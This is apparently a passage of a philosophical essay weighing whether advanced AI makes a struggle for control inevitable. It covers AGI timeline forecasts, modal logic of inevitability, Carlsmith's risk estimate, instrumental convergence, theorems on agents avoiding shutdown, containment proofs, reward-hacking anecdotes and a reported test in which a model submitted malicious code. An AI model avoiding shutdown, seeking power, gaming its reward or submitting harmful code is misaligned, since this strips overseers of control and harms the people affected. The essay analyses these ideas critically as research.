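The 2% used so far is close to what one panel of forecasters expects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The forecasts concern a commercially available AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

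The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 80% gives a rough overall forecast, which can be used to calculate the average hazard in each period.

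| Period | Chance of arrival by the end of the period | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2039–2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2050–2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2065–2100 | 80% | 2.0% |

A constant hazard of 2% from 2026 would give very similar totals, about 38% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. But the forecast stops at 2100, so we can't tell from it whether the sum of the hazards diverges. The remaining 20% covers both people who expect the milestone in 2110 and people who never expect it. The forecasters could also account for wars and bans, so the hazard in a world where research continues may be somewhat higher than in the table.

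The panel's milestone is less demanding than replacing nearly all human labour, because it leaves out physical work. The panellists were also predicting what most of them would agree on, which isn't quite the same as predicting what will exist. An earlier question had a similar problem, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting how it had reported the answers.

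### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about two similar milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided AI can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the estimate for full automation was more than 69 years later. The gap is surprising because occupations consist of tasks.

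If the hazard is constant, an even chance by 2047 implies a hazard of about 2.8% a year, while an even chance by 2116 implies about 0.7%. With *c* = 0.5%, the chance of eventual creation would be about 85% at the higher rate and 60% at the lower. A change in wording therefore greatly affects both the date and the eventual chance.

These surveys asked when machines would be able to do the work, not when businesses would use them. They also told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. An older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), began a question with "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2050. Such answers are useful estimates of *h*, but they leave out much of *c*, so they can't show that advanced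 AI will come whatever happens.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in one of the surveys. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that some questions even asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually be built. Answers to those questions are not evidence for premise 1, because the researchers were told to assume it.

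### Have forecasters expected too little?

Recent progress suggests that many estimates of the yearly chance of creating advanced AI are too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

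The latest AI Impacts survey that Todd cites, from December 2024, asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, nearly three decades before that date, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at 7%.

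Other comparisons are less one-sided. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that one group's median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. As Todd acknowledges, most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The underestimates are therefore better evidence that AI will soon surpass humans in most thinking than that it will soon replace them in most work.

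A higher hazard raises the chance of creation in the near future more than the chance of eventual creation. If the hazard were 10% instead of 2%, the chance of creation within ten years would rise from 18% to 65%. With *c* = 0.5%, the eventual chance would rise only from 80% to 96%. Forecasters whose estimates were too low may therefore have been badly wrong about the date even if they were roughly right about the eventual outcome.

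Even well-informed forecasters change their estimates of when AGI will arrive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, since it can only arrive for the first time once. These are good reasons to treat any single value of *h* as a rough guess.

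### What a median date does and doesn't show

A median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks the chance of an event reaches 50%. It doesn't show how the other 50% is divided between later years and never. Suppose two people both give 2050 as their median for advanced AI. One thinks the yearly chance will stay constant, which makes advanced AI certain eventually. The other thinks that if nobody has built it by 2050, governments will probably have found a way to prevent it permanently, and so puts the eventual chance at 55%. Someone who is sure that advanced AI will come might have a median of 2300, and someone who puts the eventual chance at 18% has no median date.

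Headlines can also omit the condition attached to a median. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming the milestone comes this century. Without that assumption, their figures imply that the chance reaches 50% only around 2057. A median also hides disagreement among experts. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends showing the range of answers.

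Even a very close forecast date may depend on people's choices. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means roughly AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) favour slowing or stopping frontier development, and researchers are among the people who would have to carry out a slowdown. Their preference doesn't make a slowdown likely, but if one happened, the 2027 forecast would no longer apply.

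## Does inevitability pass from one step of the chain to the next?

Suppose that premise 1 is true in the strongest sense, so that people will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides. This makes a struggle over control, and then a conflict, inevitable only if the links between the steps are inevitable too. That is a much stronger claim than saying that each step will in fact lead to the next.

### Inevitable links and ordinary ones

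Let *A* stand for "people build advanced AI", *S* for "there is a struggle over control" and *C* for "there is conflict". Logicians write → for "if … then" and □ for "necessarily", which can here mean "inevitably". These two arguments differ only in their second premise:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | □*A* | □*A* |
| Premise | □(*A* → *S*) | *A* → *S* |
| Conclusion | □*S* | □*S* |

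In the valid argument, every possible future contains advanced AI, and every possible future with advanced AI contains a struggle, so every possible future contains a struggle. Adding the premise that every possible future with a struggle contains conflict, □(*S* → *C*), would make conflict inevitable too.

Unlike the valid argument, the invalid one assumes only that the first step does lead to the second, not that it must. Suppose advanced AI is inevitable, and a struggle follows because a plan for shared control fails by one vote in one country's parliament. Then it is true that if people build advanced AI, there will be a struggle. But if one member had voted the other way, the same AI would have arrived without a struggle, so the struggle was not inevitable.

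Premises 2 and 3 of the chain are ordinary conditionals like *A* → *S*. Together with premise 1, they imply that there will be conflict, but adding "inevitably" to premise 1 doesn't add it to the conclusion. This matters for deciding what to do, because people may be able to avoid a conflict even if they won't in fact avoid it.

The word "inevitable" must also mean the same thing in each premise. If no single company can prevent advanced AI, and a struggle would then follow under any choices governments are likely to make, the struggle still need not be inevitable in either sense. One government might prevent the struggle by making an unlikely choice, and several companies might realistically agree not to build the AI.

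### Where the "necessarily" belongs

The sentence "If people build advanced AI, a struggle is inevitable" can mean □(*A* → *S*), that every possible future with advanced AI contains a struggle. It can also mean *A* → □*S*, that if people do build advanced AI, every possible future contains a struggle, even those in which they don't build it.

Swartz (1993) illustrates the difference with a man named Paul who has one daughter and two sons. Necessarily, anyone with one daughter and two sons has at least one son. But it wasn't necessary for Paul to have a son, since he might have had no children. Some philosophers call this mistake the modal scope fallacy, because it applies "necessarily" to only the second half of the conditional instead of the whole.

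Similarly, suppose that every possible future with advanced AI contains a struggle, and that people build advanced AI although they could have refused. They could then have avoided the struggle by not building it. The confusion does no harm if *A* is inevitable, since □*S* then follows from □(*A* → *S*). But people who merely expect advanced AI are mistaken if they think they have shown that a struggle is unavoidable.

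It is more sensible to read *A* → □*S* as a claim about time. Once people have built advanced AI, they can't undo having built it. If advanced AI were certain to lead to a struggle, the struggle would be unavoidable from that day on. But it would have been avoidable before then, which is a reason to take more care before building advanced AI.

### When nobody has a choice

People who call advanced AI inevitable usually mean that nobody can do anything about it. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen devised a logic for such claims in order to argue that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. As Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, explains, van Inwagen wrote N*p* for "*p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". He used two rules:

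- Alpha: from □*p*, infer N*p*.
- Beta: from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

Alpha implies that nobody has a choice about whether two and two make four. Beta is meant for cases such as a volcanic eruption. If nobody has a choice about whether the volcano erupts, and nobody has a choice about whether the sky goes dark if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether the sky goes dark.

Van Inwagen starts from the premises that nobody has a choice about the remote past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, it is a necessary truth that this past and these laws lead to everything people do. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about that truth either. He then applies Beta twice to conclude that nobody has a choice about anything they do.

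Beta would work the same way on the AI chain. From N*A* and N(*A* → *S*) it gives N*S*, so nobody has a choice about whether there is a struggle. From N*S* and N(*S* → *C*) it gives N*C*, so nobody has a choice about whether there is conflict.

### The coin that nobody tossed

Alpha and Beta together imply a principle that turned out to be false, even though Beta looks obvious. The principle, called agglomeration, is that N(*p* & *q*) follows from N*p* and N*q*. The derivation assumes N*p* and N*q* and takes four lines.

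1. □(*p* → (*q* → (*p* & *q*))), which is a truth of logic.
2. N(*p* → (*q* → (*p* & *q*))), from line 1 by Alpha.
3. N(*q* → (*p* & *q*)), from line 2 and N*p* by Beta.
4. N(*p* & *q*), from line 3 and N*q* by Beta.

In 1996 the philosophers Thomas McKay and David Johnson described a case in which agglomeration fails. Suppose a referee could toss a coin but doesn't. The coin doesn't land heads, and the referee has no choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, the referee has no choice about the coin not landing tails. But the referee does have a choice about whether the coin lands neither heads nor tails, since tossing it would make it land heads or tails. Alpha is very hard to doubt, so Beta must be invalid.

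*A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* (Gustafsson 2017) quotes a version of the coin example, by Erik Carlson, that also refutes Beta directly. Let *p* be "the coin does not land heads" and *q* be "nobody tosses the coin". The referee can't make sure that *p* is false, and can't make sure that *p* → *q* is false either, because that would require the coin to land tails. But the referee can make *q* false by tossing the coin.

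The same thing could happen with advanced AI. Suppose the United States and China could sign a treaty that was certain to prevent a struggle over control. The treaty would either stop the development of advanced AI or fail to stop it but lead the two countries to share control, and nobody could choose which. Suppose also that nobody could do any better than this. The governments don't sign, advanced AI arrives, and a struggle follows.

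Nobody could have made sure that advanced AI never arrived, because the treaty might have failed to stop it. Nobody could have made sure that it arrived without a struggle, because the treaty might have stopped it from arriving. But the two governments could have made sure there was no struggle by signing the treaty. So people may have a choice about whether there is a struggle, even if they have no choice about whether advanced AI comes or whether a struggle follows if it does.

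### Repairing the rule

Van Inwagen responded by changing the meaning of N. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if no human being has ever been able to do anything such that, if they did it, the truth *might* be false. In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) still describes people's abilities in terms of what "might be actual" if they acted. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because it might land heads if the referee tossed it, and so the truth that it doesn't land heads is not untouchable.

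Hausmann proves that Beta is valid on this reading. Suppose *p* and *p* → *q* are both untouchable, and take any action that someone is able to perform. If they performed it, *p* and *p* → *q* would both still be true. *q* follows from these, so it would still be true too. The proof needs only a small part of the standard logic of "if it were" statements. Hausmann thinks van Inwagen should trust the revised rule more than he does.

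The revision makes Beta safer but its premises much harder to defend. Advanced AI is untouchable only if nobody can do anything that even *might* prevent it. If somebody could bring about a treaty with a 1% chance of stopping it for good, it would not be untouchable. The history of simultaneous inventions and the rivalry between AI companies fall far short of showing that no such action exists.

Gustafsson found that one premise can keep its weaker form. Suppose nobody can make sure advanced AI never arrives, and nobody can do anything that might bring about advanced AI without a struggle. Then any action certain to prevent the struggle would also be certain to prevent the AI. But nobody can make sure of preventing the AI, so nobody can make sure of preventing the struggle. The same reasoning works for a longer chain if at most one premise has the weaker form. The whole AI chain has a starting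 premise and two links, so a defender would have to defend at least two of the three in the stronger form.

Merlussi (2022), in *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)*, defends the original rule in a different way. The coin example refutes Beta only if someone denies conditional excluded middle, a principle from Robert Stalnaker's theory of "if it were" statements. According to this principle, either the coin would have landed heads if the referee had tossed it, or it would have landed tails, and there is a fact about which, even if nobody can ever find it out.

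If the coin would have landed heads, then the referee could have done something that would have made "the coin does not land heads" false, so the premise that the referee had no choice about that is false. If it would have landed tails, the same goes for "the coin does not land tails". Either way, one of the premises is false, and Merlussi shows that Beta is valid on Stalnaker's theory. In the treaty example, there would be a fact about whether the treaty would have stopped advanced AI or led to shared control, and that fact would make one of the two premises false. This keeps the rule valid but relies on a rather weak idea of choice, because a referee who could have tossed a coin that would have landed heads did not have the power to produce heads on purpose.

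A chapter called *The Consequence Argument* describes a simpler repair, which replaces Beta with a rule that requires the link to be necessary: from N*p* and □(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*. The coin example doesn't refute this rule, and van Inwagen could use it, because determinism supplies a necessary link between the past and the present. But the rule hardly helps with the AI chain, because a struggle over control doesn't follow from the existence of advanced AI in the way that having a son follows from having two sons.

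### What Beta would need

For AI, the validity of Beta matters less than the truth of its premises. The conditional *A* → *S* is false only if people build advanced AI and no struggle follows. So N(*A* → *S*) means that nobody has any choice about whether advanced AI, if it comes, brings a struggle. But people design AI systems, decide who may own them and negotiate over them with rivals. If some of these decisions could allow advanced AI to arrive peacefully, people do have a choice about the link, and even a valid Beta can't be used to infer the inevitability of a struggle from that of advanced AI. The coin and similar examples show only that an argument of this form can fail even when both premises are true, because of the way chance affects what people can do.

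The argument also depends on who counts as "no one". Van Inwagen's revised definition is about what a human being can do, and no single human being can stop the whole AI industry. N*A* may therefore be close to the truth if N covers only individuals acting alone. But then the conclusion is only that nobody could prevent conflict alone, and governments might still be able to prevent it together. If N covers groups as well, the conclusion is the more alarming one that even groups could not prevent conflict, but the premises have to rule out every joint halt and every agreement to share control.

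A valid Beta would also help people who reject the conclusion. If they could show that governments have a choice about whether there is conflict, it would follow that somebody has a choice about at least one of the premises, though this would not show which one.

### Multiplying the steps

If each step is very likely rather than inevitable, the chance that all of them happen falls with each added step. If an argument has five steps, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. With ten such steps, it is about 35%. Each of the five steps would need about a 98% chance for all five to have a 90% chance of happening.

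The phrase "given the ones before it" is essential. For the AI chain, the correct calculation is

P(*A* and *S* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*S* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *S*).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that people build advanced AI by some date. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance of a struggle over control if they do, and a 10% chance of a struggle over control of weaker systems if they don't. The overall chance of a struggle is then 40%. The chance of advanced AI followed by a struggle is 50% × 70%, or 35%. Multiplying 50% by the overall 40% would give only 20%. That figure is too low because governments that have failed to stop advanced AI are more likely than average to be unable to cooperate, which makes a struggle more likely.

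Early steps can also make later ones less likely than they look today. For example, a frightening accident during the early steps might make governments more careful.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) estimated probabilities for a real chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, with 2070 as the deadline for all of them.

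| Premise | Chance, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
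| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically limits how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He didn't consider the estimate precise, and when he tried low and high figures for all the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also treated the product as a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive.

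Carlsmith's figures also show how little follows from granting that advanced AI is possible. Someone who treated the first premise as certain and kept the other figures would get an overall probability of about 8%. Treating that premise as certain is far more reasonable in December 2026 than it was in 2021. Treating the incentives as certain too would give about 10%. Most of Carlsmith's doubt was about whether the systems would be hard to make safe and whether people would fail to correct them. But an early arrival might make those later premises more likely, because it would leave researchers less time to make progress on safety than the 50 years Carlsmith noted.

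A 10% chance of humanity permanently losing power is far from inevitability, but still a very good reason to act. Carlsmith called even the original estimate disturbing. People who want AI risk taken seriously therefore don't need to claim that disaster is certain, which would be much harder to prove.

### How splitting a claim can mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a well-known critic of Carlsmith's method. He named the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a middling probability, and multiplies these to get a tiny number.

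The main example dates from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures the chance of passing the last two should then have been 25%, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported.

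The market price in March is better evidence of where the 2% forecast went wrong than Trump's victory, which could have happened even if the forecast was good. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and should get much better odds for the rest. Yudkowsky argues that people find it hard to make this adjustment in advance. They know they should imagine the earlier stages having happened, but they don't change their view of the world as much as they would if they actually saw it. He adds that people overlook other routes to the outcome and avoid giving probabilities close to 100%, so each extra stage lowers the product.

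Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. The example Yudkowsky considered worst was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death will one day be revived. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional on the earlier steps and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Under one of Kaufman's Facebook posts, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research project, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so the criticism can only be that people tend to choose the wrong numbers.

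Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, applies the criticism to AI. If a forecaster tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, the overall probability drifts towards 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares suspects that it reflects the format more than the evidence. *Eli's review*, another response to the report, also says that the way Carlsmith divides up the risk may push estimates down.

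Judging by Soares's figures, the format explains only a small part of the disagreement. Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises, and Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. His total with all six premises was 69%, so doubling the number of premises lowered it by eight percentage points, while the gap between Soares and Carlsmith was about 70. Carlsmith again got about 5% on the three-premise version, from 65%, 35% and 20%, though he had tried to keep his answers consistent. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people would recover from a failure.

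Soares proposes a useful check, which is to split the opposite conclusion into steps as well. Suppose humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers handle it competently (60%). The chance of survival would then be only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions weren't met, so the answer depends heavily on whether all three are necessary. He thinks that some claims do consist of many separate steps, such as the claim that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you just after you win the lottery. Others only look that way because of how they are written. Before multiplying, a forecaster has to ask whether each step is necessary and whether a single cause, such as poor cooperation between governments, would bring about several of them at once.

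### More than one route

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain gives the chance of reaching an outcome by one route, but there may be others. Suppose the three kinds of struggle over control (people against AI, people against people, and AI against AI) are independent and each has a 30% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of at least one is about 66%. An outcome can therefore be likely even though each route to it is unlikely.

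Listing routes can mislead as easily as listing steps. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give about a 65% chance that at least one occurs, so overestimating small probabilities can make almost anything look likely. The routes may also depend on one another. If the same breakdown of trust would cause all three kinds of struggle, and none would happen without it, the chance of at least one would be only 30%. If each kind ruled out the others, it would be 90%.

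## If advanced AI is built, must humans lose control of it?

Premise 2, that advanced AI will bring a struggle over control, would be much easier to defend if humans were bound to lose control of such AI. Some people think they are, because they expect an AI with almost any goal to seek power. Others appeal to proofs about what computers can't calculate, to natural selection, or to the likelihood that people will hand over decisions voluntarily. These arguments rely on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

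### Why an AI might seek power

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share a few basic drives. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, and it is convergent if it helps with a very wide range of final goals. The usual example is staying in operation. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch any after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Money, information and computing power are also useful for almost any purpose.

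As an argument for loss of control, the reasoning goes like this:

- Companies will build AI agents that are very good at achieving their goals.
- Whatever those goals are, power would help to achieve them.
- The agents will therefore seek power.
- They will seek so much of it that humans lose control, and they will succeed.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the last two steps of the argument. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse to sacrifice its other goals for power. And most people who want some power, such as a monthly salary, don't want to rule the world. The argument works only if agents care so little about the consequences that they would accept permanently disempowering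 humanity.

Training could produce such agents by accident. Developers reward behaviour they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Thorstad mentions a simulated agent that had to minimise the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks systems that broadly understand human language are much less likely to make such mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

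That exchange is weak evidence, because a system that answers correctly can still act badly. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that the model often called such an attack harmful when asked about it separately. But this kind of failure is far from an attempt to disempower humanity.

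Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, doesn't show that humans must lose control either. If it is true, making an AI more intelligent won't automatically make it kind, and developers could get its goals wrong. Loss of control would be inevitable only if developers were unable to get those goals right.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

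Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. They studied Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1. The power of a state *s* is

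Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent can get if it starts there. The difference is what the agent can still gain. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

Suppose everything an agent could do from one state has a counterpart among the things it could do from a second state, possibly with the states relabelled. The theorem is that the second state, which has more options, then has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. Here "most" means that if someone takes any reward function and shuffles its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the results favour the second state as favour the first.

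A small example shows why this matters for switching AI off. Suppose an agent's reward depends only on the state it ends up in. Shutting down leaves it in one state permanently, while continuing to run lets it settle in any of nine others. Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to these states, only one in ten gives shutdown the highest reward. In the rest, the best policy is to avoid shutdown. With 999 alternatives, shutdown would be best in only one in a thousand.

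The agents in the theorem choose perfectly, which trained systems don't. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argues that optimal policies reasonably represent highly intelligent agents, and then extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a further result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if training leaves open which of several goals it has learned. These extensions make it less important to assume perfect choice, but they also rely on assumptions about which goals training could produce.

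Counting shuffled rewards is harder to defend as a guide to real behaviour. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its force too.

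Developers also don't choose an AI's values at random. Thorstad says he would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and that this isn't a matter of luck, even though there are many other crimes he could commit against her. Training likewise makes some goals much more likely than others. This is a convincing objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that trained goals will be safe. Companies train agents to finish long tasks and get round obstacles, which might make them more inclined to seek power than agents with random goals would be.

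Even if someone proved that AI would resist shutdown, it wouldn't follow that AI would take over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

### When power is worth seeking

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) sets out a more general version. In it, an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and always maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Nobody knows which outcomes the agent values, so Tarsney treats its preferences as random. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes.

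If one choice offers every prospect that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to take it. If the choice widens the range of prospects in every direction, as gaining money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it. This partly vindicates Omohundro and Bostrom, since staying in operation normally leaves an agent with more prospects than being destroyed.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the agent's goals matter again. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Choice A lets an agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Choice B lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance and leaves each of the others at about 8%.

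| Agent's preferences | Chance of a good outcome with A | Chance of a good outcome with B |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is bad and nine are good | 100% | 92% |
| One outcome is good and nine are bad | 11% | 25% |

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. In a case like the one used in the proof, an agent that is easy to please picks option A, while one that is hard to please picks option B.

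Instrumental convergence is a much stronger reason to expect an AI to seek power when the AI has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked. The reason is far weaker in a world with many powerful rivals, where seizing power is dangerous and an AI might get much of what it wants by bargaining. People can therefore make an AI less likely to seek control by making control harder to take.

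Gaining power also needn't mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping that another suggested, so each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can gain power over the result only if another loses it.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. As Thorstad summarises the argument, intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but disempowering humans could reduce an AI's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent may also prefer to keep an option without doing everything possible to protect it. Gallow concludes that predicting dangerous power-seeking requires substantial assumptions about what the agents want.

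Tarsney doesn't find this very reassuring, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. A chance that high is a reason for caution but far from inevitability. Even Carlsmith, whose estimate relies heavily on instrumental convergence, didn't treat power-seeking as certain.

### Proofs that control is impossible

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue from computer science, without assuming anything about an AI's goals. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem for every program and input. The argument about AI has four steps.

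1. Suppose a perfect checker could tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in a harmless simulation and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if *T* finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. By checking the new program, the checker would reveal whether *T* finishes. Turing proved that no program can always do that, so the perfect checker can't exist.

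The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program. Many individual programs can be checked, some easily. One that prints "hello" and stops won't hurt anyone, and in 2009 computer scientists proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Engineers don't have to judge every possible program, because they can choose to build one they know how to check.

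A checker could also answer "I don't know". If people ran only the programs it approved, they would never run a harmful one, although they would have to give up some safe and useful programs. The halting problem doesn't prevent this. It also applies to ordinary software. No checker can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file, but people still use computers that don't lose their files.

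Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could run any program it wrote or came across, so predicting what it would do might require predicting what all those programs would do. This makes it a bad idea to give such a system unlimited freedom to act, but people could restrict which programs it may run, for how long, and which actions it may take as a result. Turing's theorem doesn't show whether those restrictions would hold against a system much cleverer than the people who designed them, which remains a serious question.

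The practical difficulty is greater than the theoretical one. Today's language models have billions of parameters that no engineer wrote, and nobody has a precise definition of "harm" to check them against, so a proof like the one for seL4 isn't possible for them yet. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee the safety of a superintelligence soon, but it doesn't show that no one ever will, or that every AI without a guarantee will escape control.

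In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy argues that people can control a system only if they can explain, predict and verify it, and that each of these has limits that no research can remove. He says a less intelligent being can't predict exactly what a more intelligent one will do, because otherwise it would be just as intelligent. He also puts the burden of proof on those who build the systems, since nobody has shown that a superintelligence can be controlled.

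Those who say an advanced AI can be controlled should bear the burden of proof when the question is whether to build it. But the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. Control may also require less prediction than Yampolskiy demands. I can't predict the moves of a chess program that would beat me, but I can predict that it will win, and I can turn it off. This comparison understates the difficulty of controlling an AI that understands its off switch and has a reason to disable it. Still, people would need only enough foresight to keep the switch working, which is much less than predicting everything the AI will do.

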